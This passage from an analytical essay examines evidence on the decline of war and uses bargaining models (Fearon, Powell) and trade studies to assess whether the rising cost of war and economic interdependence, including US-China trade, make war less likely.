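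Unlike interstate wars on the Correlates of War list, wars on Lyall's list became less frequent, from about one every 9 months between 1800 and 1950 to one every 15 months between 1951 and 2011. At the old rate, there would have been about 82 wars in the later period, but there were 49. If wars followed a Poisson process with an unchanged rate, the probability of 49 or fewer would be below 0.0001. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the probability of as few as occurred is about 3 percent, which is still fairly strong evidence of a decline.

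Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown in the largest quarter of wars, but they calculated that their test would probably have missed one. Even for the larger half of wars, it had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent drop. The evidence is therefore weak for the most dangerous wars. The study's data also end before the war in Ukraine, which the researchers judged had almost surely ranked in the largest quarter by March 2023.

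Spagat and colleagues chose 1950 partly for historical reasons. In Korea, first the North and then the American-led UN forces tried to unify the country by force, and both failed after heavy losses. They argue that the superpowers learned from the war to keep later wars limited. That is plausible, but it explains a date already identified in earlier statistical work.

Lyall's list is a better guide to how violent the nineteenth century was, but a less direct test of whether states fight each other less, because it includes colonial conquests and conventional civil wars. Some of the fall must reflect the end of colonial expansion, and some may reflect a shift from conventional fighting to guerrilla war, which the list mostly leaves out.

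### Why competent tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Lyall's list has 3 wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers in the nineteenth century, 7 from 1900 to 1950 and 4 from 1951 to 2011, or one every 33 years, then one every 7, then one every 15. Such wars were about half as frequent after 1950 as in the era of the world wars, but about twice as frequent as in the nineteenth century. The rate for the whole period from 1800 to 1950 was also one every 15 years, so there is no change from that baseline.

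Another part comes from the choice between raw deaths and deaths adjusted for population. Cirillo and Taleb's average wait for a conflict with 5 million deaths falls from 93 years to 35 when they scale past death tolls up to today's population. Clauset tests only raw deaths, while Spagat and colleagues use both measures and find stronger evidence of decline in the adjusted figures.

Clauset and van Weezel also require different amounts of evidence. Clauset starts from the assumption that nothing has changed and rejects it only if the record would be very improbable under that assumption. Van Weezel treats a probability of 66 percent as enough to call a decline likely. Someone could accept both calculations and still hold that war has probably become less deadly relative to population.

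There is good evidence that an exceptionally violent period ended around 1950, and fairly good evidence that conventional wars have started less often since then. There is only weak evidence on whether a war on the scale of the world wars has become less likely. Knowing how wars grow that large helps answer that question.

### How wars become very large

A war could become very large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. Clauset and colleagues compared these possibilities using yearly battle deaths in civil and interstate wars from 1946 to 2008. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get what they call an escalation factor, so a war with 2,000 deaths one year and 6,000 the next has a factor of 3.

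Large wars became large by escalating. They were not unusually long and did not usually begin with intense fighting. Each additional year of war carried about a 10 percent chance that deaths would roughly double and about a 1 percent chance that they would rise tenfold or more. Sharp falls were about as common as sharp rises. If the yearly risks are independent, a five-year war, which has four year-to-year changes, has about a 34 percent chance of doubling in intensity at least once and a 4 percent chance of a tenfold jump.

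Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less intense, but large interstate wars did not. States can tax and conscript on a scale that rebels cannot, and alliances can draw in more states. When Clauset and colleagues simulated interstate wars without escalation, they got too few very large ones. Adding escalation let them closely reproduce the sizes of interstate wars over two centuries.

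The result is less secure for interstate wars than for civil wars. Only 18 wars in the interstate group lasted long enough to provide any escalation factors, so the simulations use those from civil wars. The best-fitting version also starts each war at 20 times the size of a civil war and lets it escalate twice a year. It shows that escalation can explain the largest wars, but other versions also fit the data. The model cannot show whether nuclear-armed powers would escalate as other states have.

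If the pattern holds, the risk of a very large war depends on how many wars start and how long they last. Halving the number of interstate wars would roughly halve the risk, even if governments became no better at controlling them. Small conflicts such as those of 2025 would also add to the risk, even when they kill few people, because any of them could escalate.

Escalation also makes the cost of war very hard to predict at the start. Clauset and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may itself deter governments from starting a war.

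## When a costlier war is a less likely war

Wars have always been costly, and governments have fought them anyway. Anyone who argues that a higher cost makes war rarer (premise 4 of the argument) has to explain why the old cost did not prevent the old wars. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave this question its standard form, as a puzzle about bargaining. War destroys things that both sides value, so whatever division of land or power a war ends in, both governments would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and save the lives and money. This is true even if each side expects to gain more than it loses, because a war can be better than surrender and still be worse than a settlement. Fearon asked what stops two governments from finding a settlement that both prefer to fighting.

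### The bargaining range

Suppose that two states, A and B, both want a province, and give the whole province the value 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p* and B wins all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, both measured as fractions of the province's value. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *a*. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 1 − *p* − *b*, so A's share has to stay below *p* + *b*. Both prefer peace as long as

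*p* − *a* < A's share < *p* + *b*

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever war costs anything and widens as either side's cost rises.

Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds, which makes fighting worth $50 − $20 = $30. Both therefore prefer any split that leaves each more than $30. If fighting cost $35 each, it would be worth only $15, and both would prefer any split that left each more than $15.

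The costs in this model are relative to the prize. If a province's revenue halves, *a* and *b* double, even though the armies and their weapons are the same. Angell's claim that conquest no longer pays is therefore a claim about *a* and *b*, just as a claim about deadlier weapons would be.

The model raises a problem for premise 4. If both governments know *p*, *a* and *b*, A can demand a share just below *p* + *b*, and B will accept because fighting would be worse. They settle whether the costs are 0.3 or 0.01, so the higher cost changes the terms of the settlement but leaves the chance of war at zero. A higher cost makes war less likely only if it helps to overcome whatever keeps governments from settling.

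Fearon thought two obstacles could keep even rational governments from reaching a deal. One side may have private information and a reason to lie about it, or one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal. He also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, but he doubted they were common, since governments can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even with an indivisible prize, the obstacle is a promise that nobody can enforce. Two states could toss a weighted coin that gave each the same odds as war, and both would do better than by fighting, but nothing would make the loser accept the result.

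### When one side hides its cost

Suppose A would win a war half the time, so *p* is 0.5. B knows its own cost of fighting, but A knows only that this cost is either 0.1 or 0.3, both equally likely. A makes one demand, which B can accept or resist by force.

If A demands 0.6 of the province, B always accepts, because the 0.4 it keeps is at least as good as war even if its cost is only 0.1. If A demands 0.8, B keeps 0.2. A B whose cost is 0.3 accepts that, but a B whose cost is 0.1 would rather fight. So the bold demand brings A 0.8 half the time and a war worth 0.5 − *a* the other half, an average of

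0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.5 − *a*) = 0.65 − *a*/2

This is more than the 0.6 from the safe demand only if *a* is below 0.1. A government whose own cost is 0.05 therefore gambles and faces a 50 percent chance of war, while one whose own cost is 0.15 makes the safe demand and avoids war. Here the higher cost makes war less likely, as premise 4 requires.

The change can be more gradual. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, each rise in A's cost slightly lowers both A's best demand and the chance of war.

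| A's own cost | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0% |

Fearon proved more generally that a government in A's position runs some risk of war if its own cost of war is low enough, and none if that cost is high enough.

A rise in B's cost also makes war less likely, provided A knows about it. If new weapons add 0.05 to B's cost, whichever kind of B it is, the safe demand becomes 0.65, the bold demand becomes 0.85, and A gambles only if its own cost is below 0.05. Suppose instead that every cost rises by half, so that B's is now either 0.15 or 0.45. A then gambles if its own cost is below 0.15. If A's own cost was 0.08 and is now 0.12, it still gambles. War costs 50 percent more but is no less likely, because A's uncertainty about B has grown in proportion to the cost.

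This qualifies the suggestion by Clauset and colleagues that governments may hold back because nobody can predict how large a war will become. Shared uncertainty works like an added cost of war if governments dislike risk. But A's gamble goes wrong because the other side knows something that A doesn't and keeps it secret.

B could try to prevent the war by announcing that its cost of fighting is low. But B would announce the same thing if its cost were high, because A would demand less if it believed the announcement. A therefore learns nothing, and Fearon proved that such announcements do not change the risk of war. He found this pattern in July 1914. On 18 July, Germany's secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia,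 but the warning did little to change minds in Berlin.

A government can make its warning believable by taking a step that a bluffer would not dare to take, such as mobilizing troops. Such steps work because they carry a real risk of war, so the effort to prevent a miscalculation may start the fighting. A government may even fight to hide how costly war is for it, because if it gives way in one dispute, other rivals may conclude that it will give way to them too. Fearon notes that some scholars explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way.

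Governments can also disagree about *p*. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved, but they could not explain their confidence without giving away their plans. When the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1, the excess narrows the bargaining range, and no settlement is possible once it exceeds *a* + *b*. If the Russians put their chances at 95 percent, the excess was 0.45. Costs of 0.2 each would not have left room for a deal, but costs of 0.25 each would have. Higher costs can therefore make a settlement possible even when the two sides are more overconfident.

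Fearon doubted that secrets explain most overconfidence. Rational leaders who met a surprisingly stubborn opponent should conclude that it was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of leaders reasoning that way in a crisis. Poor judgement may explain more, and it can also distort estimates of the cost of war.

In the two-cost example, A takes the same gamble whichever kind of B it faces, and it does not control whether war follows. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are therefore necessary for war but not sufficient. Explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about how often wars happen. It cannot be refuted by a single war between states with a great deal to lose, or confirmed by a single crisis that ends peacefully.

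### When power is shifting

Uncertainty about an opponent's aims is a poor explanation for some wars. Powell points to the 1930s, when Britain kept making concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It became readier to fight as it learned more, and war came as the uncertainty lifted. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

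A commitment problem can produce war between governments that know everything about each other. Suppose A is growing stronger. It would win a war today with probability 0.3, and a war next year or later with probability 0.6. Suppose also that war permanently destroys a tenth of the province's value.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the province's yearly value from then on. If it waits, A will be able to get 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 by fighting next year, so A will not settle for less, and B will keep at most 0.46. A could give B the whole province this year to avoid war, but one year's gain would not make up for losing at least 0.17 in every later year. Both would be better off if A could commit to limiting its demands once it is stronger, but nothing would hold A to that promise, so B attacks now.

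In general, if the rising state's chance of winning is about to grow by Δ, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, the declining state prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*

This holds for governments that care about the future nearly as much as the present. Powell describes it as comparing the size of the shift in power with the surplus that peace would save.

Greater destruction prevents war here only if it is large enough to outweigh the shift. When war destroys 10 percent of the prize, a shift of more than 11 percentage points leads to war. When it destroys 15 percent, the shift has to exceed about 18 points. The shift in the example is 30 points, so raising the destruction from 10 to 15 percent would not prevent war, but raising it to 30 percent would. If war would destroy half the prize or more, no shift is large enough to cause a preventive war. A small increase in destruction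 may therefore not deter a declining power that fears a fast-rising one. This matters for any technology that could shift power quickly, as advanced AI might.

In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried that Russia's growing military power would let it press harder in the Balkans without a war, and Russia could not have made a believable promise to hold back. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, but it made them more willing to take the risk.

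Land can create the same problem if it is a source of strength. Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939, probably to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. An advantage to striking first can also create the problem, because a government that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. If striking first adds a fraction *f* to a state's chance of winning, and being struck first subtracts the same amount, Powell's condition for war becomes 2*f* × (1 − *d*) > *d*. Fearon thought a first-strike advantage rarely causes a war by itself. Even the leaders of 1914, who had extreme ideas about the advantage of attacking, had lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

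Powell also compares the cost of war with the cost of staying at peace, much as Kant did when he worried about standing armies. Suppose that two equal states each hold half of a prize, and each spends 0.1 of its value every year on forces to deter the other, leaving each with 0.4. If a war would destroy a tenth of the prize but rid the winner of its rival and the need to arm, an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so fighting is the better choice. War would be worse than peace only if it destroyed more than a fifth of the prize. Any government that relies on costly weapons to deter war therefore also raises the cost of peace. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that if the United States had to pay for deterrence against the Soviet Union indefinitely, the burden might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship.

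### Leaders who do not pay, and goals without a price

So far A and B have each acted like a single person who suffers whatever the country suffers. Fearon set aside leaders who shift the burden of war onto soldiers and citizens, although he thought such cases very important in practice.

In the example with B's hidden cost, a ruler of A who feels none of the war's cost has an *a* of zero. He demands 0.8, which carries a 50 percent chance of war, and would do so even if the cost to his own population doubled. Kant described such a ruler, who loses none of his banquets by going to war. His callousness alone does not eliminate the bargaining range, because B still has something to lose and will make concessions to avoid war, but it removes the restraint that would have kept him from demanding too much.

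A ruler may also gain something from war that his country does not. Powell models a faction in power that expects a victory to strengthen its hold on office. Suppose that it has an even chance of keeping power if it accepts a settlement, and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. Whoever holds power takes nine tenths of the state's wealth. The state would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. For the country as a whole, a settlement giving it 0.54 of the prize is as good as war. The ruling faction would need 0.89, but the other state will give no more than 0.64, so they fight, although both countries would do better by settling. With these numbers, war would have to destroy about 28 percent of the prize before the other state would offer enough to satisfy the faction.

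A government's goals can also weaken the effect of cost. Because *a* measures the cost relative to the prize, it is close to zero for a government that sees the prize, such as a holy city or national unity, as almost priceless. If such a government's *a* doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the chance of war in the table above falls only from about 49 to 47.5 percent. If a government values the fight itself, for the sake of honour or revenge, its cost is below zero. When it gains more from fighting than its opponent loses, the bargaining range is empty, and no settlement can satisfy both. Fearon assumed that governments do not enjoy war for its own sake. That is probably right for most governments, but the exceptions matter because a higher cost affects them least.

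### The side with more to lose

Even when a higher cost does prevent war, the two sides do not share the benefit equally. If they split the gain from peace evenly, A's share of the prize is

*p* + (*b* − *a*) / 2

With even odds of winning and costs of 0.2 each, A gets half. If B's cost rises to 0.4, A gets 0.6. The bargaining range is wider and peace is probably safer, but B has given up a tenth of the prize, and it will have to concede more again whenever a new dispute arises.

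B therefore has a reason to make war less damaging to itself, for instance by buying fewer essential goods from A, even though this may make war more likely. The choice is rational because B alone benefits from its stronger position in every negotiation, while both countries share the added risk.

### A model of the United States and China

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) quantifies this dilemma by combining a model of bargaining with a detailed model of world trade. It measures the cost of war by its opportunity cost, the percentage by which a country's real consumption would be lower in war than in peace. Everyone can estimate this part, but each leader also has a private view of what else war would cost or bring, including territory and prestige.

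When a dispute arises, each leader announces how much war would cost in total. If the announcements are compatible, the leader who claimed the higher cost concedes half the difference, and there is peace. This gives each of them a reason to understate the cost. A leader may even announce a negative cost, which amounts to claiming to prefer war. If the two announcements add up to less than zero, the talks fail and the countries fight. Under the best bargaining rules that the leaders could choose, the chance of settling a dispute is

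((cost to A + cost to B) / η)², up to a maximum of 100 percent

where η, the Greek letter eta, measures how widely the leaders' private views of war can vary.

| Cost to each side (% of consumption) | η | Chance of settling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 14 | 28 | 100% |
| 13.5 and 13.5 | 28 | 93% |
| 13 and 13 | 28 | 86% |
| 14 and 14 | 30 | 87% |

The formula expresses premise 4 and its main qualification. A higher combined cost makes a settlement more likely, and a wider spread of private information makes it less likely. If both grow in proportion, the chance of a settlement stays the same, as in the example where every cost rose by half. The formula leaves out shifts of power from one year to the next, so it covers only wars that come from hidden information. When Mayer and colleagues extended the model to include an autocrat who enjoys waging war, the chance of peace fell and the other side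 had to make larger concessions.

An estimate for the United States and China uses trade data from 1995 to 2020 and assumes a conventional war that reduces output by 13 percent and disrupts trade as past wars have. It excludes deaths. On these assumptions, the cost of war to the United States peaked in 2014 at 14.4 percent of consumption. Most of that is the assumed loss of output, and trade ties account for about 1.3 percentage points.

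Trade thus adds about a tenth to the other costs of such a war. That is less than in the Second World War, when lost trade raised the cost to the countries fighting it by roughly a third, according to an estimate reported in Thoenig (2024), *Trade policy in the shadow of war*. But even a small part of the cost can matter in the formula. If China's figures were the same as the American ones, removing trade ties would lower each country's cost from 14.4 to 13.1 percent, and a 100 percent chance of settling would fall to about 83 percent.

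Only some trade has this effect. Thoenig, who applied the same approach to Russia and Ukraine, found that imports from the rival make peace more likely, while imports from other countries tend, for plausible values, to make it less likely. A country that can import from elsewhere loses less by going to war with its rival.

The balance of dependence changed as well. Mayer and colleagues calculate that in the mid-1990s China had more to lose from a war and was making concessions worth about 0.2 percent of American consumption to keep the peace. By 2015 these concessions had disappeared because the United States had come to depend more on Chinese goods. An American government might well want to reverse this, but in the model, raising the cost of importing from China by 25 percent would cut Chinese sales to the United States to about a third of their 2018 level. War would then cost both countries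 less, and the chance of settling a dispute would drop by about 3 percentage points.

The risk of war changes what the best tariff is. A large buyer can gain from a tariff even in peacetime, because the tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. Mayer and colleagues put the best American tariff on Chinese goods at 13 percent if the government ignores the risk of war, and at 8 percent if it takes that risk into account.

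These results depend heavily on η, which nobody has measured. Mayer and colleagues wrote that diplomats and intelligence agencies would be the right people to estimate it. Lacking an estimate, they chose the value at which the chance of settling a dispute in 2018 just reaches 100 percent. The baseline chance of peace is therefore an assumption, and any fall in the combined cost from its 2018 level adds to the risk. If η were somewhat smaller, the United States could reduce its dependence a little without adding risk, because the chance of settlement would stay at 100 percent.

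A larger η would change the advice in the other direction. When the starting chance of a settlement is 70 percent or less, moderate tariffs bring a security gain, because the country benefits more from making a likely war less costly. The best tariff returns to 13 percent only if the starting chance is below 60 percent. So the case for keeping up trade with a rival weakens as war becomes more likely.

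Mayer and colleagues also take disputes as given and ask only how they end. Their formula leaves out disputes that trade creates, such as those over a tariff, a port or a supply of minerals.

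## How connections restrain states and how they are used to coerce them

Premises 1 and 2 are that states have become more connected and that connection makes war costlier. For this to keep the peace, ties such as shipping contracts and foreign-owned factories must affect a government's decision whether to fight. Political scientists and economists have proposed four ways this could happen. Governments may fear losing trade. They may use economic ties to show resolve without fighting. People who profit from peace may press for it. And if production crosses many borders, a conqueror may gain little by taking territory. All four depend on conditions that often don't hold, and ties that restrain one government can give another a way to coerce it.

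### The fear of losing trade

Most versions of the commercial peace, the theory that trade makes war less likely, rely on states' fear of losing trade. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) argued in *Investing in the Peace* that this fear usually fails to prevent disputes, because a rival can exploit it. Suppose A and B dispute $100, and each also gains $10 from trade as long as they stay at peace. This makes B more willing to give way, but A knows this and demands $10 more, so B is as likely to resist as before and the risk of war is unchanged.

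This example leaves out that A would also lose $10, which gives it a reason to be careful. The previous section's example can show the difference this makes. There, A's cost of fighting was 0.2 of the prize, and B's was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. Suppose that a war would also destroy trade worth 0.1 of the prize to any state that depends on it.

| Who would lose the trade | A's best demand | Chance of war |
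|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 25% |
| Both | 0.60 | 0% |
| Only B | 0.65 | 12.5% |
| Only A | 0.55 | 12.5% |

When both states depend on the trade, B's dependence leads A to demand more, and A's own dependence leads it to demand less. These effects cancel, so A makes the same demand as before, but B now always accepts it. When only one state depends on the trade, the risk of war falls by half as much, and the dependent state has to accept a worse deal.

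Gartzke and colleagues have a stronger argument about the size of economic losses, which are usually small compared with the stakes of a major war. If the trade were worth only 2 percent of the prize to each side, the chance of war would fall from 25 to 20 percent. They concede that fear of losing trade may occasionally deter minor quarrels, where the loss can exceed the prize.

Trade also tends to be low between the countries that most need its restraint. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, argued that firms foresee conflict and trade less between countries that may fight, so the pairs most at risk have the least to lose. Russia and Ukraine fit this pattern. Russia bought 25.7 percent of Ukraine's exports in 2012 and 9.9 percent in 2016, after the fighting of 2014, and its share of Ukraine's imports fell from 32.4 to 13.1 percent, according to figures that Thoenig (2024),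 in *Trade in the shadow of war*, takes from a study by Korovkin and Makarin. Russia was still Ukraine's largest trading partner, but a Russian government considering a larger invasion had much less trade to lose than a decade earlier.

### Which kind of dependence matters

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a cut in trade if the cut hurts before its government has time to respond. It is vulnerable if the cut still hurts after it has found other suppliers or learned to do without. Sensitivity can matter in a crisis that lasts weeks, but a cut that a government expects to recover from within a year gives it little reason to avoid a war it thinks will benefit it for decades.

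Trading partners are rarely equally vulnerable to each other. Hirschman argued that a country's dependence on a partner is determined by how well it could replace that partner, as a buyer and as a seller. Because replacement is hard to observe, most later researchers used trade flows instead. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, simulated replacement by cutting trade between each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies. In their model, buyers who lose a supplier turn to their remaining suppliers of the same input, in proportion to what they already bought from each. Prices stay fixed, so some buyers go short, and a factory that lacks one input cannot simply use more of another.

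In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as much as the other, as a share of its economy, if trade between them stopped. Only one pair in seven was close to balanced. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if trade with the United States stopped, while the United States would lose about 1 percent or less in either case. Belarus would lose more than a tenth if trade with Russia stopped. By this measure, most trade belongs in the lower rows of the table above, where it lowers the risk of war somewhat but also gives one side better terms.

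In the same simulations, the United States is the stronger side against China, despite its trade deficit. Mayer and colleagues, who let prices adjust, found that China's greater exposure had disappeared by 2015. The results may differ partly because the models allow different amounts of adjustment. The simulations also divide each economy into only 50 industries, so a mineral that only one country refines is not modelled separately but included in a much larger category.

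Trade with third countries can weaken the restraint, as Thoenig found for Russia and Ukraine. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2005) applied the same logic to the whole world in *Make trade not war?* and predicted that globalization would make wars between distant countries rarer and wars between neighbours more likely. They noted that the average distance between countries in military disputes had halved since about 1950, which fits the prediction, though decolonization also created many new neighbours over the same period.

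Dale Copeland, an American political scientist, argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that governments act on the trade they expect rather than the trade they have. Suppose trade brings a country 5 units a year, and a sudden cut-off would cost it 10 because its industry has come to rely on imports. If it thinks trade has a 90 percent chance of continuing, the relationship is worth

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5

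If it puts the chance at 50 percent, the value is −2.5, even though trade has not fallen. The country now has a reason to escape its dependence, possibly by seizing what it needs. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, and Japan's leaders then went to war partly to take the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Trade therefore restrains a dependent government only while it believes that its partner will keep selling, and nobody can enforce a promise to do so.

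### Breaking ties to show resolve

Gartzke and colleagues thought that ties prevent war mainly because a government can break them to show that it is willing to fight. In the bargaining example, A may demand too much because it doesn't know how much war would hurt B, and B can't convince it with words alone. Suppose that B can cut off trade before A makes its demand. If war would hurt B only a little, B is ready to fight over a bad offer. It would lose the trade in a war anyway, so it gives up little by cutting it first. If war would hurt B a great deal, B would rather keep the trade and accept a worse settlement. When B does cut trade, A therefore learns that B is probably willing to fight and makes a better offer, which B accepts.

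A government can show resolve by cutting economic ties only if it is able to stop the flow and the loss is too painful for a bluffing government to accept. The loss should also hurt the opponent. Gartzke and colleagues compare a state that harms only itself to a man who cuts off his own limb to prove his resolve, which is convincing but leaves him weaker in the next round of bargaining. They expect investment to work better than trade as a signal, because investors react to small changes in political risk, while goods may keep moving.

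Their two historical cases only partly fit. During the Agadir crisis of 1911, Germany demanded compensation for French expansion in Morocco. Talks broke down in July, and French and British funds began leaving German banks. The financial crisis that followed in September threatened the mark's link to gold, and in November Germany recognized Morocco as a French protectorate. The withdrawals signaled resolve only if the French and British governments were behind them. If nervous bankers acted on their own, Germany learned about the bankers' fears but not how far France would go. Whatever Germany may have learned, the three countries still went to war in 1914.

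During the Suez crisis of 1956, while Britain and France were attacking Egypt, the United States began selling pounds on 5 November and threatened to block British access to the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire on 6 November. But Gartzke and colleagues admit that Washington might not have used force in any case. Suez is therefore stronger evidence that a country with a strong economy can make a dependent ally stop a war than it is that economic signals reveal a hidden willingness to fight.

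### Firms that profit and factories that are hard to capture

The two other mechanisms work inside the economy. Exporters, investors and workers in export industries lose when trade stops, so they may press their governments to settle disputes. The political scientist Etel Solingen argued that coalitions of such groups in neighbouring countries can strengthen one another and create regions of peace. For this to work, the groups must have access to decision-makers, stand to profit less from war than from trade, and outweigh those whom trade harms.

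The last condition has become doubtful in the United States. A commentary published by the Singaporean news organization CNA (2026) argued that trade with China brought large gains overall but concentrated losses on some workers and industries, and that the resulting anger fed nationalism and protectionism. Even where exporters dominate, their influence may not prevent war. The political scientist Paul Papayoanou argued that business interests can keep a state that is content with the existing order from confronting one that is not. The aggressive state can then threaten those interests and expand at less risk.

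Production across borders may restrain governments by reducing what they could gain from conquest. The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquering an advanced economy has become less rewarding because its factories are only part of international supply chains. A conqueror might seize a plant that assembles aircraft parts, but not the foreign firms that supply its designs, software and components, and those firms could take their business elsewhere. Countries that depend on foreign suppliers for their weapons would also find it harder to fight alone. Brooks thought these changes made the great powers safer from one another, but he did not expect the same effect everywhere.

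Brooks's argument is a modern form of Angell's claim that conquest is unprofitable, with supply chains in place of credit. It applies if the conqueror wants the economy, the economy needs its foreign links, and foreign firms actually leave. An oil field or a mine still produces after conquest with few outside partners, and a government that wants a port, a buffer zone or a historic province may not care whether the factories close. The argument therefore explains why nobody tries to annex Belgium better than it explains why Russia tried to annex eastern Ukraine.

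### Whether war ends trade

States have reason to fear losing trade only if war reduces it. The economists Reuven Glick and Alan Taylor tested this with data from 1870 to 1997. According to Thoenig, they found that trade fell by an average of 85 percent between countries at war and by 12 percent with neutrals, and that both took about ten years to recover. A study of the years after 1950 found a smaller drop of about 38 percent between opponents and no drop in trade with third countries. Its sample leaves out the world wars and includes disputes in which nobody fired a shot.

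The 85 percent figure may be too high even for direct trade, because trade statistics for warring countries often have gaps, which some researchers have filled with zeros. The figure also leaves out goods that travel through a third country. Barbieri and Levy (1999), in *Sleeping with the Enemy*, followed seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

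Governments at war often let some trade with the enemy continue. The political scientist Mariya Grinberg finds in *Trade in War* (2025) that they consider how long the enemy would need to turn a good, or the money earned from it, into fighting power, and how much their own economy would suffer without the trade. They ban a product if trading it could help the enemy before the war is likely to end, unless losing the trade would do lasting damage at home.

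How much trade with the enemy a state bans therefore depends heavily on how long it expects the war to last. In August 1914, Britain expected a short war, and it allowed exports of hemp, flax and tallow to Germany for the first six months. It also imported German hosiery needles under licence because its textile mills could not run without them. Britain entered the Second World War expecting a long fight for survival and banned far more, although it still let in German dyes.

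Ukraine followed a similar course, as Grinberg (2026) describes in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*. It banned direct imports from Russia in April 2022, more than six weeks after the invasion, and direct exports in September. Russian gas kept flowing through Ukrainian pipelines until January 2025. Much of that gas was bound for buyers further west, so this is evidence that Ukraine tolerated Russian business, not that the two countries still needed each other's markets. Some Ukrainian goods, such as oil seeds sold through Armenia, also kept reaching Russia through third countries.

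These findings do not contradict Glick and Taylor. Grinberg studied which trade governments permit, and she notes that submarines, blocked roads and the price of insurance can reduce trade far below what governments allow. Even if a government lets a tenth of its former trade continue, the country can still suffer most of the loss that ending all trade would cause.

Trade among countries that are not fighting recovers much faster. About 14 percent of the world's sea trade and 30 percent of its container trade normally pass through the Red Sea, according to ITF's *The Red Sea Crisis* (2024). When the Houthis began attacking ships there in late 2023, many ships sailed around Africa instead. CSIS's *The Global Economic Consequences of the Attacks on Red Sea Shipping Lanes* estimates that this added 30 to 50 percent to the sailing time between Europe and Asia. *Come sail your ships around me*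 (2026), a study of monthly trade data, finds that trade on routes that usually use the Suez Canal fell sharply but rebounded within months. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the countries trading on these routes were sensitive to the attacks but not very vulnerable to them. The study suggests the fear of disrupted trade may deter less than liberal theories assume. That inference is stronger for bystanders than for belligerents, who would lose each other's markets and not just a shipping route.

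Grinberg concludes that trade deters only a long war for survival, and that the United States and China are unlikely to fight one because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. She thinks they would more likely fight a short war on the periphery and keep trading. But governments can only guess how long a war will last. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and was still fighting four years later. Leaders who remember such mistakes may fear that the short war they plan will become a long one, in which they would lose much more trade.

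A quarrel can also reduce trade without any fighting. After France opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, trade between France and the United States fell by about 9 percent, according to a firm-level study that Thoenig cites. Neither country imposed sanctions or new trade barriers, and neither was about to attack the other. If a quarrel already causes part of the trade loss that war would bring, the governments involved have less left to lose by going to war.

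### Dependence as a weapon

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. Many global networks, such as payments, data traffic and the supply of specialized parts, run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Hirschman's version of coercion rested on one country's dependence on another's market, but a hub can also give a state power over countries with which it has few direct dealings. The United States, for example, can punish countries with which it hardly trades by excluding their banks from payments in dollars.

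China used such a position in 2025. Rare earths are 17 metals that go into magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced wider controls that would also have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the October measures for a year.

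Grinberg thinks that American analysts overestimate the harm such a cut-off can do. In a short crisis, American manufacturers could draw on stocks available around the world, and if China stopped selling only to the United States, they could buy through intermediaries at a higher price. China would have to cut off the whole world for a long time to stop American arms production. She also argues that the higher prices would last only as long as the crisis, whereas subsidies for American producers would be a permanent expense.

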